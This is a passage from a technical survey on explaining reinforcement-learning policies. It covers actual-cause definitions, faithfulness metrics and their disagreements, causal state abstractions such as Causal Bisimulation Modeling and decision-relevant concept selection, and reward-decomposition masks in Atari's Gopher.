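A factor X is necessary for the action a in state s if changing X alone would change the action, that is, if π(s with X set to x′) ≠ a for some other value x′. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The cart's lamp passes this test and the hazard fails it, so the test rules out a factor that merely accompanies the real cause.

A factor can pass the test and still be only part of the explanation. In an example from *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), a forest fire requires both lightning and a dropped match, and each counts separately as a cause. If a cart turned only when a lamp and a siren were both on, each would be necessary, but neither alone would be enough to predict a turn.

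The opposite error, missing a real cause, is harder to deal with. Suppose a new cart turns if the lamp or the siren is on, and today both are on. Either signal would have been enough by itself, as in the fire with two arsonists. Switching off only one changes nothing, so neither passes the but-for test, and a tester who switched off one signal at a time would wrongly conclude that the cart ignores both.

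Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause repairs the but-for test by allowing changes to other variables. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out its three conditions:

- AC1: the proposed cause and the event both actually happened.
- AC2: some change to the proposed cause would have prevented the event, given a permitted setting of the other variables.
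- AC3: no smaller part of the proposed cause meets AC1 and AC2.

The versions of the definition differ in what AC2 permits. In the original version, the tester may set other variables to values they did not actually have, for example by silencing the siren, so the lamp and the siren each count as a cause. To limit this freedom, the definition also requires that the cart still turn in the altered setting when the lamp is on, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values.

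In Halpern's modified version, the tester can hold other variables only at their actual values. The siren therefore has to stay on when the lamp is switched off, so the turn still happens and the lamp is not a cause by itself. Preventing the turn requires switching off both signals, so the cause is the pair, and the lamp and the siren are each "part of a cause". Halpern proves that any single condition that is part of a cause in the modified version is a cause in the older ones.

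Holding variables at their actual values helps identify the cause when one event preempts another that would have had the same effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is the cause.

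By the same reasoning, two policies with identical behaviour can have different actual causes. Suppose one cart always checks both the lamp and the siren, while another checks the lamp first and listens for the siren only if the lamp is off. The two carts turn in exactly the same situations. When both signals are on, the second cart doesn't hear the siren. If we hold fixed that the siren goes unheard, switching off the lamp would stop the turn, so the lamp alone is the cause in this cart. Experiments on inputs and actions can't reveal which policy a cart has, so someone has to look inside the program to find out.

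For most purposes, it is enough to change factors in groups as well as singly, but the number of groups grows quickly. With 20 factors, there are 190 pairs and over a million possible groups. Schmidt and colleagues' definition avoids the problem for redundant signals because it starts from sufficiency. "Lamp on" and "siren on" each guarantee a turn, so both qualify without anyone switching either off.

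### Independence and interventional consistency

If an explanation ties different factors to different parts of the reward, the factors ought to be distinguishable. Lu and colleagues ask for the smallest possible

Σ_{i≠j} I(ᾱ^i; ᾱ^j),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. This catches a set of masks that all highlight the same region. Like fidelity, it depends on the data. The hazard and the lamp share about 0.72 bits in the cart's training runs and none when two coins set them. Unrelated factors that the agent ignores, such as a wall clock and the colour of the floor, would get a perfect score. Correct factors may get a poor one, since an agent that seeks a treasure and avoids a monster needs to know its own position for both. Lu and colleagues accept that such overlap is often inevitable.

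For masks, the paper approximates the shared information by (|ᾱ^i| + |ᾱ^j| − |ᾱ^i ∩ ᾱ^j|) / |s| and describes this as the overlap. If the terms are the sizes of the masked regions, the formula gives the combined area the masks cover, counting any overlap once, whereas the overlap itself would be |ᾱ^i ∩ ᾱ^j| / |s|. Two separate masks that each cover 10% of the picture would then score 0.2, higher than the 0.1 for two identical ones. The paper also describes higher scores as better in one place and lower scores as better in another.

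The criteria so far mostly judge factors. Interventional consistency judges a whole simplified model, by whether it responds to interventions as the detailed system does. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, state the exact form as

τ_#[P_L^(i)] = P_H^(ω(i)) for every intervention i.

L is the detailed model and H is the simplified one. The map τ summarises the detailed variables, τ_# gives the resulting distribution of summaries, and ω translates each detailed intervention into a simplified one. Intervening in L and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening in H.

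In one simplified model of the cart, the hazard causes the turn. A tester leaves a spill in place and switches off the lamp. The real cart goes straight, but the cart in the model still turns because the spill is still there, so the model fails. The model would pass if testers could only add or remove spills with the sensor connected.

Exact agreement is rarely achievable, so Kekić and colleagues minimise an average discrepancy D instead:

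L_cons = E_i[ D( τ_#[P_L^(i)], P_H^(ω(i)) ) ].

The tester chooses the distribution of interventions over which the average is taken. A simplified model with a single constant variable would satisfy the equation perfectly. To exclude such a model, Kekić and colleagues fix in advance an outcome that the simplified model must contain, and they compute the cause and the outcome from separate sets of variables. Using separate sets also rules out the "turning states" trick, because a cause cannot then be a relabelled copy of its effect.

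Even so, they warn that many consistent simplifications may exist. They prove that the simplification is unique, up to rescaling and shifting, if noise enters the detailed model additively and meets a technical condition, the cause has a nonzero effect, and consistency holds exactly for all interventions. A learned model is only approximately consistent, so the proof does not strictly guarantee that it is unique.

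### Stability and usefulness to a person

A stable explanation stays the same across similar states. If E(s) is the explanation for state s and d measures the distance between states, one simple score is

P( E(s) = E(s′) | d(s, s′) ≤ ε ).

An explanation gets a low stability score if it cites the lamp in one frame and a scratch on the wall in the next while the cart carries on as before. But "It did that because of its training" is perfectly stable and gives no information about the action. Some instability is also correct. When the lamp goes out, fewer than 6% of the pixels change, but the action changes, so the explanation should too. It therefore makes more sense to compare explanations only between neighbouring states in which the policy gives the actions the same probabilities.

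Lu and colleagues treat sensitivity to small changes as a merit. In the video game *Gopher*, their masks differ between two consecutive frames that look almost identical, and they regard this as essential for explaining single steps. But this doesn't show whether the agent uses the difference between the frames, which one could test by changing the pixels that differ and checking whether the agent's action changes.

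Usefulness to a person needs people to measure it. One score is the gain in how well they predict the agent:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it, on states they have not seen.

*From Approximation to Emergence* requires an explanation to be faithful to the computation, legible to humans and broad enough to hold across examples, and argues that any two of these are not enough. For instance, a faithful account of a network's mechanism can be too large to understand. A printout of the network's weights is perfectly faithful but would presumably not help a reader.

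Bad explanations can pass the prediction test too. People who believed the cart avoids hazards would predict its actions perfectly on cases from training. An explanation that reveals the action would also raise their accuracy. A person's sense of having understood is weaker evidence than either kind of accuracy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on their own subjective reading of the masks, and leave a user study to future work.

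People can also make predictions from an explanation without having evidence that it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that describes a language model's internal state in words and then checks whether a second system can reconstruct the state from the description. One kind of description is that the state responds to words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. Successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the state. Testing whether the state causes the model to soften bad news requires intervening on the state.

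### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse why measures that all claim to test faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. They cover explanations of single outputs that either give each input feature an importance or select a subset of features. Each measure, they argue, has the form

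Faith(e; x, s) = A_{ω∼ν}[ ℓ(ω; s) ].

Here e is the explanation, x is the input, and s is the model's score for the output being explained. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs are compared with x. The rule ℓ rates the model's response in each comparison, and A combines the ratings, usually by taking the mean.

They fit eight existing measures into this form, in three families. Some check whether the stated importances predict how the score changes. Others check whether disturbing the chosen features moves the score, which is close to necessity. The rest check whether the chosen features support the score by themselves, or whether it stays put when the other features change, which is close to sufficiency. One measure from each family is enough to show the conflict:

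- infidelity = E_I[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ], where φ lists the importances and I is a random change to the input;
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the chosen features);
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(the chosen features alone).

Low values are good for infidelity and sufficiency, and high values for comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues use a constructed model for their demonstration and ran no experiments on trained models. The constructed model has four on-off features. Its score is 20 with all four on, and switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importances to the features, and the last two measures use the two features with the highest importance in each explanation.

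| Importances of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first predicts every single change exactly but comes last on the other two measures. Its top two features, 1 and 2, support a score of only 1 by themselves, and the model still scores 6 without them. Removing the top two features of the other explanations leaves scores of 5 and 1. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do in practice. As some evidence from real models, Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that metrics for saliency maps do not all measure the same notion of fidelity.

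Their case study concerns the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit. It reconstructs a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for dividing the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved profile among the possible reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the entry for credit use were a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

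Changing one factor at a time would fix this case but fail for a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad, as in the lamp-and-siren problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct measure. They advise choosing the comparisons, the judging rule and the way of combining results to suit what the explanation claims, the rules it must satisfy and its purpose. They also advise reporting those choices and the reasons for them.

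They do not apply this to policies, but the form carries over easily. The hazard rule's two fidelity scores for the cart, 100% and 50%, differ only because ν differs. An inspector deciding whether to certify the cart has good reason to include combinations that training never produced, and to use the worst result over the four combinations instead of the mean. By that measure, the hazard rule scores 0% and the lamp rule 100%. An engineer investigating one collision could use a much narrower ν that covers only altered versions of that run.

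## Grouping states by what matters to the decision

To test whether the cart follows the hazard or the lamp, someone first has to propose those two factors. This is easiest when the state is a list of named variables, such as the positions of blocks on a table, or when there is a list of candidate concepts. Finding factors in raw pixels is a separate problem. Most methods for choosing factors come from research on speeding up learning, where the goal is to drop variables the task does not need. An explanation should instead drop the variables the policy does not use, which may differ if the policy is flawed.

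### Early work on causal states

Crutchfield and Young defined causal states in 1989. Two histories h and h′ of actions and observations belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

This is the coarsest grouping that loses nothing useful for prediction. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the next observation from the history, then built approximate causal states from what the network learned. They tested the method on grid mazes, the 3D game VizDoom and Atari games with a flickering screen. Because the classes contain histories instead of single frames, they can reflect which way a ball is moving.

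The word "causal" is a little misleading, since the definition involves only prediction, not intervention. It also keeps more detail than most explanations need. If one history revealed red wallpaper and another revealed green, they lead to different predictions of future images, so they belong to different causal states even if the agent ignores the walls. The later paper *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025), which deals with noisy observations, uses a weaker definition, in which a causal state need only predict the reward and the next underlying state as accurately as the full observation does.

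*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* limited the abstraction to variables that affect the reward. In a block MDP, each observation comes from exactly one underlying state. The method needs data from several environments, because a causal relationship should hold in all of them while a coincidence may not. It first looks for variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment, then for variables that predict those variables just as consistently, and so on until it finds no more. These variables are the reward's causal ancestors, and keeping only them gives a bisimulation.

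Suppose the cart drives in two buildings, and the lamp works in one but lights at random in the other. For a given action, the hazard predicts the reward equally well in both buildings and the lamp does not, so this procedure would keep the hazard and discard the lamp. The basic version assumes linear relationships, while a second version learns the representation by gradient descent without that assumption.

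### Causal Bisimulation Modeling

Another approach learns once how the environment works and reuses the result for many tasks. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) keeps every variable that the agent can control, whatever the reward. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that this can keep variables a task doesn't need and leave out ones it does. A robot that has to stack one block would still track every other block it could move. A self-driving car would ignore traffic lights, because it can't change them and they don't alter how it moves.

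Their own method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling, adds the reward. It starts with the dynamics, meaning the rules by which each variable changes. For every pair of variables, it estimates how much the current value of s_j helps to predict the next value of s_i when all the other variables and the action are already known:

CMI = E[ log ( p(s_i′ | x) / p(s_i′ | x without s_j) ) ].

Here x contains all the current variables and the action, and CMI stands for conditional mutual information. If the CMI is at least 0.02, the method draws an arrow from s_j to s_i.

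The second step repeats this calculation with the reward in place of s_i′, to find the variables that affect the reward directly. The third step follows the arrows backwards and adds every variable that influences those variables through the dynamics. The method now keeps a traffic light if running a red light reduces the reward. Finally, it sets the other variables to zero before passing the state to the policy. If the list of variables changes during training, the method resets the policy and retrains it on stored experience.

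Much of the technical work concerns the first step. A block on a table stays still until the gripper touches it, and networks that output the next position directly tend to smooth over this sudden change. Wang and colleagues instead train a network to score possible next values, so that the true value scores higher than 512 false ones. An existing method for estimating CMI from such scores tended to overestimate it, so Wang and colleagues subtract the score computed without s_j from the score computed with it, and penalise sharply peaked scores.

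They compared the two kinds of network on simulated robot-arm tasks, after adding 20 irrelevant variables that follow the robot's action and 20 that vary at random.

| Measure | Network outputs the next value | Network scores possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arrows, block environment | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Correct arrows, tool environment | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Variables correctly kept or dropped, picking up a block | 53.2% | 95.7% |
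| Variables correctly kept or dropped, stacking | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Variables correctly kept or dropped, using a tool to fetch a block | 80.0% | 98.8% |

A gain of 3 percentage points in the arrows led to a gain of 19 to 43 points in the abstraction. This is probably because one false arrow into a relevant variable adds another variable and all its ancestors to the abstraction. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues supplied the true list of variables that affect the reward, so the table does not test the second step.

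With a learned reward model, the method found the minimal set of objects needed for the stacking task. The task-independent abstraction also kept two unneeded blocks and the irrelevant variables that follow the action. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the task-irrelevant variables with random noise, the success rate stayed about the same for policies with the minimal abstraction but fell for policies with the task-independent one.

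### From the task to the policy

Training a policy this way partly explains its behavior, because the policy does not receive the dropped variables and so they cannot affect its actions. A user still cannot tell from this which of the remaining variables the policy uses, or how. The explanation also does not apply to a policy already trained on the full state.

If we apply the method unchanged to the cart's policy, it wrongly drops both the lamp and the hazard. The two always coincide in the training log, so leaving out either one does not make the reward harder to predict, and both get a CMI of zero. Wang and colleagues advise collecting data with varied policies to break up coincidences, but nothing the cart does can separate the lamp from the hazard while the sensor connects them. The sensor also violates the method's assumption that variables do not affect each other within a single time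 step. If a tester sets the lamp and the hazard independently, the method keeps only the hazard, which affects the reward but not this cart's choice.

Three changes would adapt the method to explain a policy. It would predict the policy's action instead of the reward, and it would use states in which a tester has set the variables independently. It would also keep only the variables that affect the action directly, since a policy without memory responds only to the current state. For the cart, this leaves only the lamp. The explanation would still need a rule that links the remaining variables to the action.

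Even then, an average over states can hide a rare dependence. Suppose the cart reverses its usual choice whenever a certain sticker appears, which happens at random in one state in a thousand. The CMI between sticker and action is about 0.008, below the threshold of 0.02, so the method would drop the sticker. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the scoring networks tended to miss dependencies that were necessary but infrequent. Someone looking for dangerous exceptions would do better to use the largest effect a variable has in any state.

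### Selecting decision-relevant concepts

Sometimes the raw variables are too detailed to explain anything, and a person or a language model can suggest a list of K yes-or-no concepts instead. Raman and colleagues study how to pick k of them. The chosen concepts form a state abstraction, so the researchers count a concept as relevant to the decision if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions.

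To measure the damage from merging two states, they use the largest difference between their action values:

D(s, s′) = max_a | Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) |.

The abstraction error ε is the largest D among all pairs of states that the concepts fail to distinguish. A result from the theory of state abstraction then limits how much value the best policy on these concepts can lose compared with the optimal policy:

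loss in any state ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice with four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay or move to a neighbouring position, and it earns 1 point for each step that it starts at position 1 or 3. The concept "the number is even" separates the rewarding positions from the others. With γ = 0.9, a policy that uses only this concept earns 9.5 on average over the starting positions, which is optimal. The concept "the number is divisible by 3" groups positions 1, 2 and 4 together, so the agent moves away from position 1 when it should stay, and its average drops to about 9.1.

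In the same example, the guarantee is too loose to be useful for the second concept. Staying is worth 10 at position 1 but 8.1 at position 2, so ε is 1.9 and the bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. The actual loss is at most 0.9 in any position, and no policy can earn more than 10. The bound correctly gives zero loss for the first concept.

Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, chooses the concepts by solving an optimisation problem. Let Y(s, s′) be 1 if the algorithm counts two states as separated and 0 otherwise. It minimises

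Σ D(s, s′) · (1 − Y(s, s′))

under these constraints:

- it selects at most k concepts;
- Y(s, s′) can be 1 only if some selected concept has different answers in s and s′;
- among pairs of states where the original policy acts differently, it separates at least a fraction ρ.

For explaining a policy, the last constraint matters more than the sum. Suppose the states are the four combinations of hazard and lamp, only one concept is allowed, and the run ends after the cart's choice. The action values then depend on the hazard but not on the lamp, so the sum alone would select "there is a hazard". But there are four pairs of states between which the cart's action differs. The lamp separates all four and the hazard only two, so with ρ = 0.75 the algorithm has to select "the lamp is lit". If the states came only from the training log, the two concepts would tie.

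Raman and colleagues prove that a version of the algorithm finds the smallest possible ε for k concepts. That version sets ρ to 0 and adds a constraint that forces the algorithm to separate pairs in decreasing order of D. Their experiments use ρ = 0.75 and leave out the ordering constraint, which lowered the reward in a pole-balancing task. The proof therefore does not cover the version they tested, which could accept one very bad merger in exchange for many small improvements. They also prove that if the estimated action values are off by at most δ, ε increases by at most 4δ.

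Another version, DRS-log, allows for mistakes in detecting the concepts. If a detector is right with probability p and its errors are independent, two states that differ in the concept look different with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.905 for a detector that is 95% accurate and 0.745 for one that is 85% accurate, so it can be worth selecting a second concept that separates the same states.

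The experiments cover pole balancing, a grid world with a key and a door, the Atari games *Pong* and *Boxing*, and a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes. In each environment, Raman and colleagues used their algorithm to select a quarter of the available concepts and trained a new policy on them. They compared this with choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose answers vary most, and choosing those that best account for differences in action values. When the policy received the correct answer for every concept, their algorithm beat the best alternative by 159% in pole balancing, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in the grid world and 5% in *Boxing*, but did poorly in *Pong*. Selection took less than ten minutes in every environment. *Pong* has 228 candidate concepts and so 2^228 possible combinations of answers, but only 1,951 occurred in 200,000 steps of play.

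Good selection also made human corrections more useful. With undertrained policies and detectors, and with half of the selected concepts corrected, the algorithm's reward was 87% higher than the best alternative's in the grid world and 40% higher in pole balancing, but only 4% higher in *Pong* and 0.5% higher in *Boxing*. However, a short list of concepts can limit performance, as in pole balancing, where two concepts held the agent to 38 points out of 100.

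In the grid world, the algorithm selected on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces and none of the five for the key's horizontal position. Such a list may not explain the original agent, because the experiments score new policies by their reward, and a new policy can earn as much as the original while choosing different actions. To explain the original agent, a user would have to set ρ close to 1 and then measure fidelity, which is unnecessary if the user can deploy the new policy instead.

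### Causes of a property

Dropping a whole variable is often too crude. A taxi's battery level may matter a lot when the taxi is far from a charger and hardly at all when parked next to one. Schmidt and colleagues therefore build their abstraction from conditions on the values of variables, treating a cause as a minimal set of conditions that guarantees an effect.

In the main example, an electric taxi on a 3 by 3 grid has to carry a passenger without running out of battery. The state consists of the coordinates x and y (each from 0 to 2), the battery level (from 0 to 5), and whether the passenger is on board. This gives 108 combinations, of which the model contains 93. Passengers board at (0, 0), and the charger is at (2, 2). A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the taxi gets stuck in traffic. Both outcomes use up charge. The number of states grows to about 8,200 on a 10 by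 10 grid and about 10 million on a 100 by 100 grid.

**Effect sets.** The user first chooses a property, here the lowest achievable probability of ever running out of battery, and the method computes it for every state. This probability depends on the combination of position and charge, but not on the passenger. If the taxi is two moves from the charger, it will fail to get there with probability 0.028 if it has enough charge to attempt three moves, and 0.19 if it has enough for only two.

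A threshold then separates the states that show the effect from the others. The threshold can be relative to the value of the starting state. For example, a starting value of 0.5 and a margin of 10% give thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55. The effect can be good, such as a low risk of running out, or bad, such as a high risk.

**Causes.** The method next translates each state into yes-or-no conditions called predicates. An ordered variable gets one predicate for each level above the lowest, so a battery level of 3 makes "battery ≥ 1", "battery ≥ 2" and "battery ≥ 3" true and the two predicates for higher levels false. An unordered variable such as colour gets one predicate for each value. The method searches for the minimal sets of predicates that guarantee the effect, then selects a few of these sets that together cover every state in the effect set.

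**The partition.** States that satisfy exactly the same causes go into one class, so n causes give at most 2^n classes. One class for the taxi is

battery ≥ 1 and x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2,

which means that the taxi is at the charger and its battery is not empty. This class merges up to ten combinations of battery level and passenger status, and a person can read it without knowing anything about the method. By contrast, a partition that only drops irrelevant variables would remove the passenger and keep up to 54 combinations of position and battery level.

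Schmidt and colleagues call this grouping the one-shot partition. They also define an iterative partition, built by finding the causes of an initial effect set, then the causes of being likely to reach that set, and so on. The iterative partition has more classes and preserves more detail about states with intermediate values.

### Three ways to build the abstract model

A partition gives the classes but not the probabilities of moving between them, and states in the same class may have different transition probabilities. Suppose states q and r share a class, and action b leads to state s with probability 0.1 from q but never from r. Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways of handling this difference.

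| Abstract model | Probability of reaching s from the class {q, r} | Bounds the true value? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.05 | No |
| Interval model | anything from 0 to 0.1 | Yes |
| Stochastic game | 0.1 or 0, because an opponent picks q or r | Yes |

Averaging over merged states can make the highest achievable probability of reaching a target look too low or too high. In one counterexample, the true value is 0.6, but the averaged model gives 0.5 when two states are merged and 1 when three are merged.

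The interval model gives a best-case and a worst-case value by varying the probabilities within their intervals, and the true value always lies between the two. The game gives the same kind of guarantee by letting the opponent either help or hinder the agent. Its bounds are often tighter because the opponent has to pick an existing state in the class, whereas the intervals can allow combinations of probabilities that match no state in it.

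A drawback of the game for explanation is that a state's class may not determine the action. The agent chooses its action after the opponent has picked a state, so two states in the same class can get different actions. In the other two models, every state in a class gets the same action.

### Size, policy quality and transfer

Schmidt and colleagues tested their abstractions on standard models of grid worlds, network protocols and a resource scheduler. The one-shot partition kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. Dropping whole variables didn't reduce the number of states in 38% of the benchmarks, because every variable mattered in at least some states.

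Policy quality was more mixed. A score of 0 means a policy is optimal, and 1 means it is as bad as the worst possible policy. The iterative partition did best, but it gave good policies on only 5 of 14 benchmarks and narrow bounds on 10. Weighted averages gave near-perfect policies in almost half of the experiments, despite having no guarantee. The interval model's bounds ran from 0 to 1 on about half of the benchmarks, so they were uninformative there. Good effect sets generally worked better than bad ones. The method did poorly on artificial models where the outcome depends on a single state, because these can end up with just two classes.

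Causes from a small model can also be reused on a larger one. Schmidt and colleagues took causes from models with around 10,000 states and applied them to versions with around 100,000 and a million states. The abstractions again kept less than 20% of the states. The resulting policies were close to optimal on several large models but as bad as possible on others. Causes computed directly on the medium-sized models usually gave better policies for those models, though some of these computations had not finished after 12 hours.

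The method's main drawback is that it must start by finding the effect set, which requires knowing every transition probability and solving the whole model. A user who can do that already has the optimal policy. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating the causes from data or from small models in future work.

The abstraction also explains a property of the model rather than the behaviour of a trained network, because the value of a state is the best that any policy could achieve from it. A taxi next to the charger with plenty of charge counts as safe even if the network driving it always turns away from the charger.

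Two changes to the effect set would fix this, although Schmidt and colleagues tested neither. To explain the network's actions, the effect set could contain the states in which the network chooses a particular action, such as driving towards the charger. Finding them takes one run of the network per state, without solving the model, so the only difficulty is the number of states. To explain the network's failures, one could compute the probability of running out of battery under its own policy instead of the best one. The taxi that turns away from the charger would then count as unsafe, and the causes would describe the positions and battery levels from which the taxi runs out of battery under the network's policy.

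## Distilling causal factors from images and rewards

An agent that plays a video game receives pixels, not a list of variables or concepts from which to build an abstraction. But if the agent can earn several kinds of reward, these offer a way to divide up the picture, because different objects on the screen tend to matter for different rewards. Lu and colleagues use this idea in an explanation method called causal state distillation. It extends reward decomposition, an older technique that explains a choice by the rewards the agent expects but does not connect them to anything in the picture.

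### Splitting the reward

In the Atari game *Gopher*, the agent controls a farmer who protects carrots from a gopher. In the version that Lu and colleagues use, hitting the gopher earns 0.8 and filling a hole before the gopher gets out earns 0.15. Most agents learn a single value for each action that covers both rewards. Reward decomposition splits the reward into parts, r = r¹ + … + r^K, and learns a separate value Q^i for each one. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

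a* = argmax_a Σ_i Q^i(s, a).

Each Q^i estimates the future reward of one kind, assuming that the agent keeps choosing by the total. To explain why the agent took action a₁ rather than a₂, one compares the parts:

Δ_i(s, a₁, a₂) = Q^i(s, a₁) − Q^i(s, a₂).

This is the reward difference explanation, which Lu and colleagues take from Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019). In one frame of *Gopher*, the farmer moves left instead of moving left and striking at the same time (LEFTFIRE).

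| Reward part | LEFT | LEFTFIRE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | 0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | 0.349 |

The ground reward slightly favours LEFTFIRE, but the gopher reward favours LEFT by about eight times as much, so the agent chooses LEFT. This explanation reflects how the agent actually chooses, which is by adding up these numbers. But the numbers are only estimates, and a badly trained network could give LEFT a value of 0.882 even if moving left never caught the gopher.

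The claim is also easy to test. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes agents that multiply each part's value by a weight before adding the values, whereas standard reward decomposition sets every weight to 1. A designer can change the weights after training to alter the agent's behaviour. In the *Gopher* frame, lowering the gopher weight below about 0.12 should switch the choice from LEFT to LEFTFIRE, because 0.12 × 0.396 is about 0.047. Setting the ground weight to zero should not change the choice.

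The table does not show what on the screen makes the gopher reward look more promising on the left, so Lu and colleagues drew a saliency map for each part using GradCAM, a standard method based on the network's gradients. The map for the ground value highlighted the scoreboard. They call this putting the effect before the cause, since the score changes as a result of the reward.

They then also trained the network to predict each part of the immediate reward. Maps for these predictions highlighted more relevant areas, such as the farmer's body and the ground at the far left, though not precisely. The extra task lowered the agent's best score by about 8%, from 15.62 to 14.43. Lu and colleagues suggest that the value maps are worse because a value compresses many future steps into one number, which can distort the causal structure. Their method therefore looks for the parts of the picture that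 predict immediate rewards.

### The causal graph

Lu and colleagues assume that two groups of factors produce each frame. The causal factors α affect the agent's action and reward, and the non-causal factors β affect only the picture. As a structural causal model:

S := f_S(α, β, U_S)

A := f_A(α, U_A)

R := f_R(α, A, U_R)

The U terms are independent noise. In *Gopher*, α would include the positions of the farmer, the gopher and the holes, while β would include the displayed score. Each reward part r^i depends on a subset ᾱ^i of the causal factors, and these subsets can overlap.

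In this graph, a single set of factors determines both the action and the reward. For the corridor cart, α would have to include both the lamp, which determines the action, and the hazard, which determines the reward. The graph also rules out, by definition, the possibility that the agent reacts to the score.

To find the factors, a network called the encoder, ψ, turns the frame into features. For each reward part, a mask network m^i then gives the features weights, usually between 0 and 1:

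ᾱ^i = m^i(s) · ψ(s).

Training has four objectives:

- Invariance: maximise Σ cos(ψ(s), ψ(s_inter)), where s_inter is the frame after an intervention on β and cos measures how similar two sets of features are.
- Sufficiency: minimise E‖Σ_i R_θ(ᾱ^i, a) − r‖, where R_θ predicts a reward part from the masked features and the action.
- Sparsity: maximise Σ_i H(s | ᾱ^i), the uncertainty about the full frame that remains for someone who knows only the masked features.
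- Orthogonality: minimise the mutual information Σ_{i≠j} I(ᾱ^i; ᾱ^j).

Without the sufficiency requirement, constant features and empty masks would satisfy the other three requirements. Even with it, one mask could predict the whole reward while the rest stayed empty. Lu and colleagues point out this trivial solution and recommend an extra incentive that ties each mask to its own part of the reward.

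### Changing the score through the Fourier transform

The invariance objective needs a frame in which only β has changed. Lu and colleagues choose β by hand, and for Atari games they choose the displayed score. They change the frame through its Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. They rely on an earlier finding that the phase preserves what is recognisable in an image, while the amplitude holds low-level statistics. The procedure has three steps:

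1. Pick a second frame s′ at random from a set of frames without the score.
2. Mix the amplitudes of the two frames, Â(s) = (1 − λ)A(s) + λA(s′), where λ is a random number between 0 and a chosen limit.
3. Combine the mixed amplitudes with the original phase of s and transform the result back into an image.

This is a poor intervention on the score. Each wave extends across the whole image, so changing its amplitude also changes the pixels that show the farmer and the gopher. The shapes and positions of the digits depend largely on the phase, which stays the same. Under Woodward's conditions, an intervention on the score should change the action only through the score, but this one could change it through the gopher. The objective probably teaches the encoder to tolerate mild changes in contrast and texture more than to ignore the score. Replacing only the digits in the original frame would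 be simpler.

### Small weights can keep information

For sparsity, Lu and colleagues rewrite the objective:

H(s | ᾱ^i) = H(ᾱ^i | s) + H(s) − H(ᾱ^i).

They treat the first term as negligible because the frame determines the masked features. The second term does not depend on the mask, so they only need to make H(ᾱ^i) small. In practice, they reduce an upper bound on it proportional to Σ log|m^i(s)| and add a penalty of Σ|m^i(s)|, both of which fall as the weights shrink.

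But shrinking a weight does not delete the feature. If the mask multiplies a feature by 0.01, the next layer can learn to multiply it by 100 and recover it. The scaling lowers a continuous feature's entropy by log 100 but leaves its mutual information with the frame unchanged. Apart from rounding, only a weight of exactly zero removes the feature, so the networks may still make full use of a region that looks dark in the mask. Masks limited to 0 and 1, or random noise added after masking, would avoid this problem.

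The masks are also coarser than they look. For the Atari games, the encoder has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The filters' sizes and step lengths make each feature depend on a window of 36 by 36 pixels, about 18% of the 84 by 84 frame. A single bright spot in the mask could therefore reflect anything in that window.

### Two ways to train the masks

Lu and colleagues propose two versions of the method, R-Mask and Q-Mask. R-Mask needs only the total reward. On the Atari games it works as follows:

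1. The agent computes each Q^i from the full frame, takes the action with the highest total (apart from occasional random actions), and stores the result.
2. Every 20 steps, training updates the encoder for invariance, the reward networks for sufficiency and the masks for sparsity. Every 100 steps, it updates the masks for orthogonality.
3. Every 20 steps, training adjusts the sum of the Q^i to fit the actual total reward.
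4. Also every 20 steps, it adjusts each Q^i to fit the predicted reward part R_θ(ᾱ^i, a).

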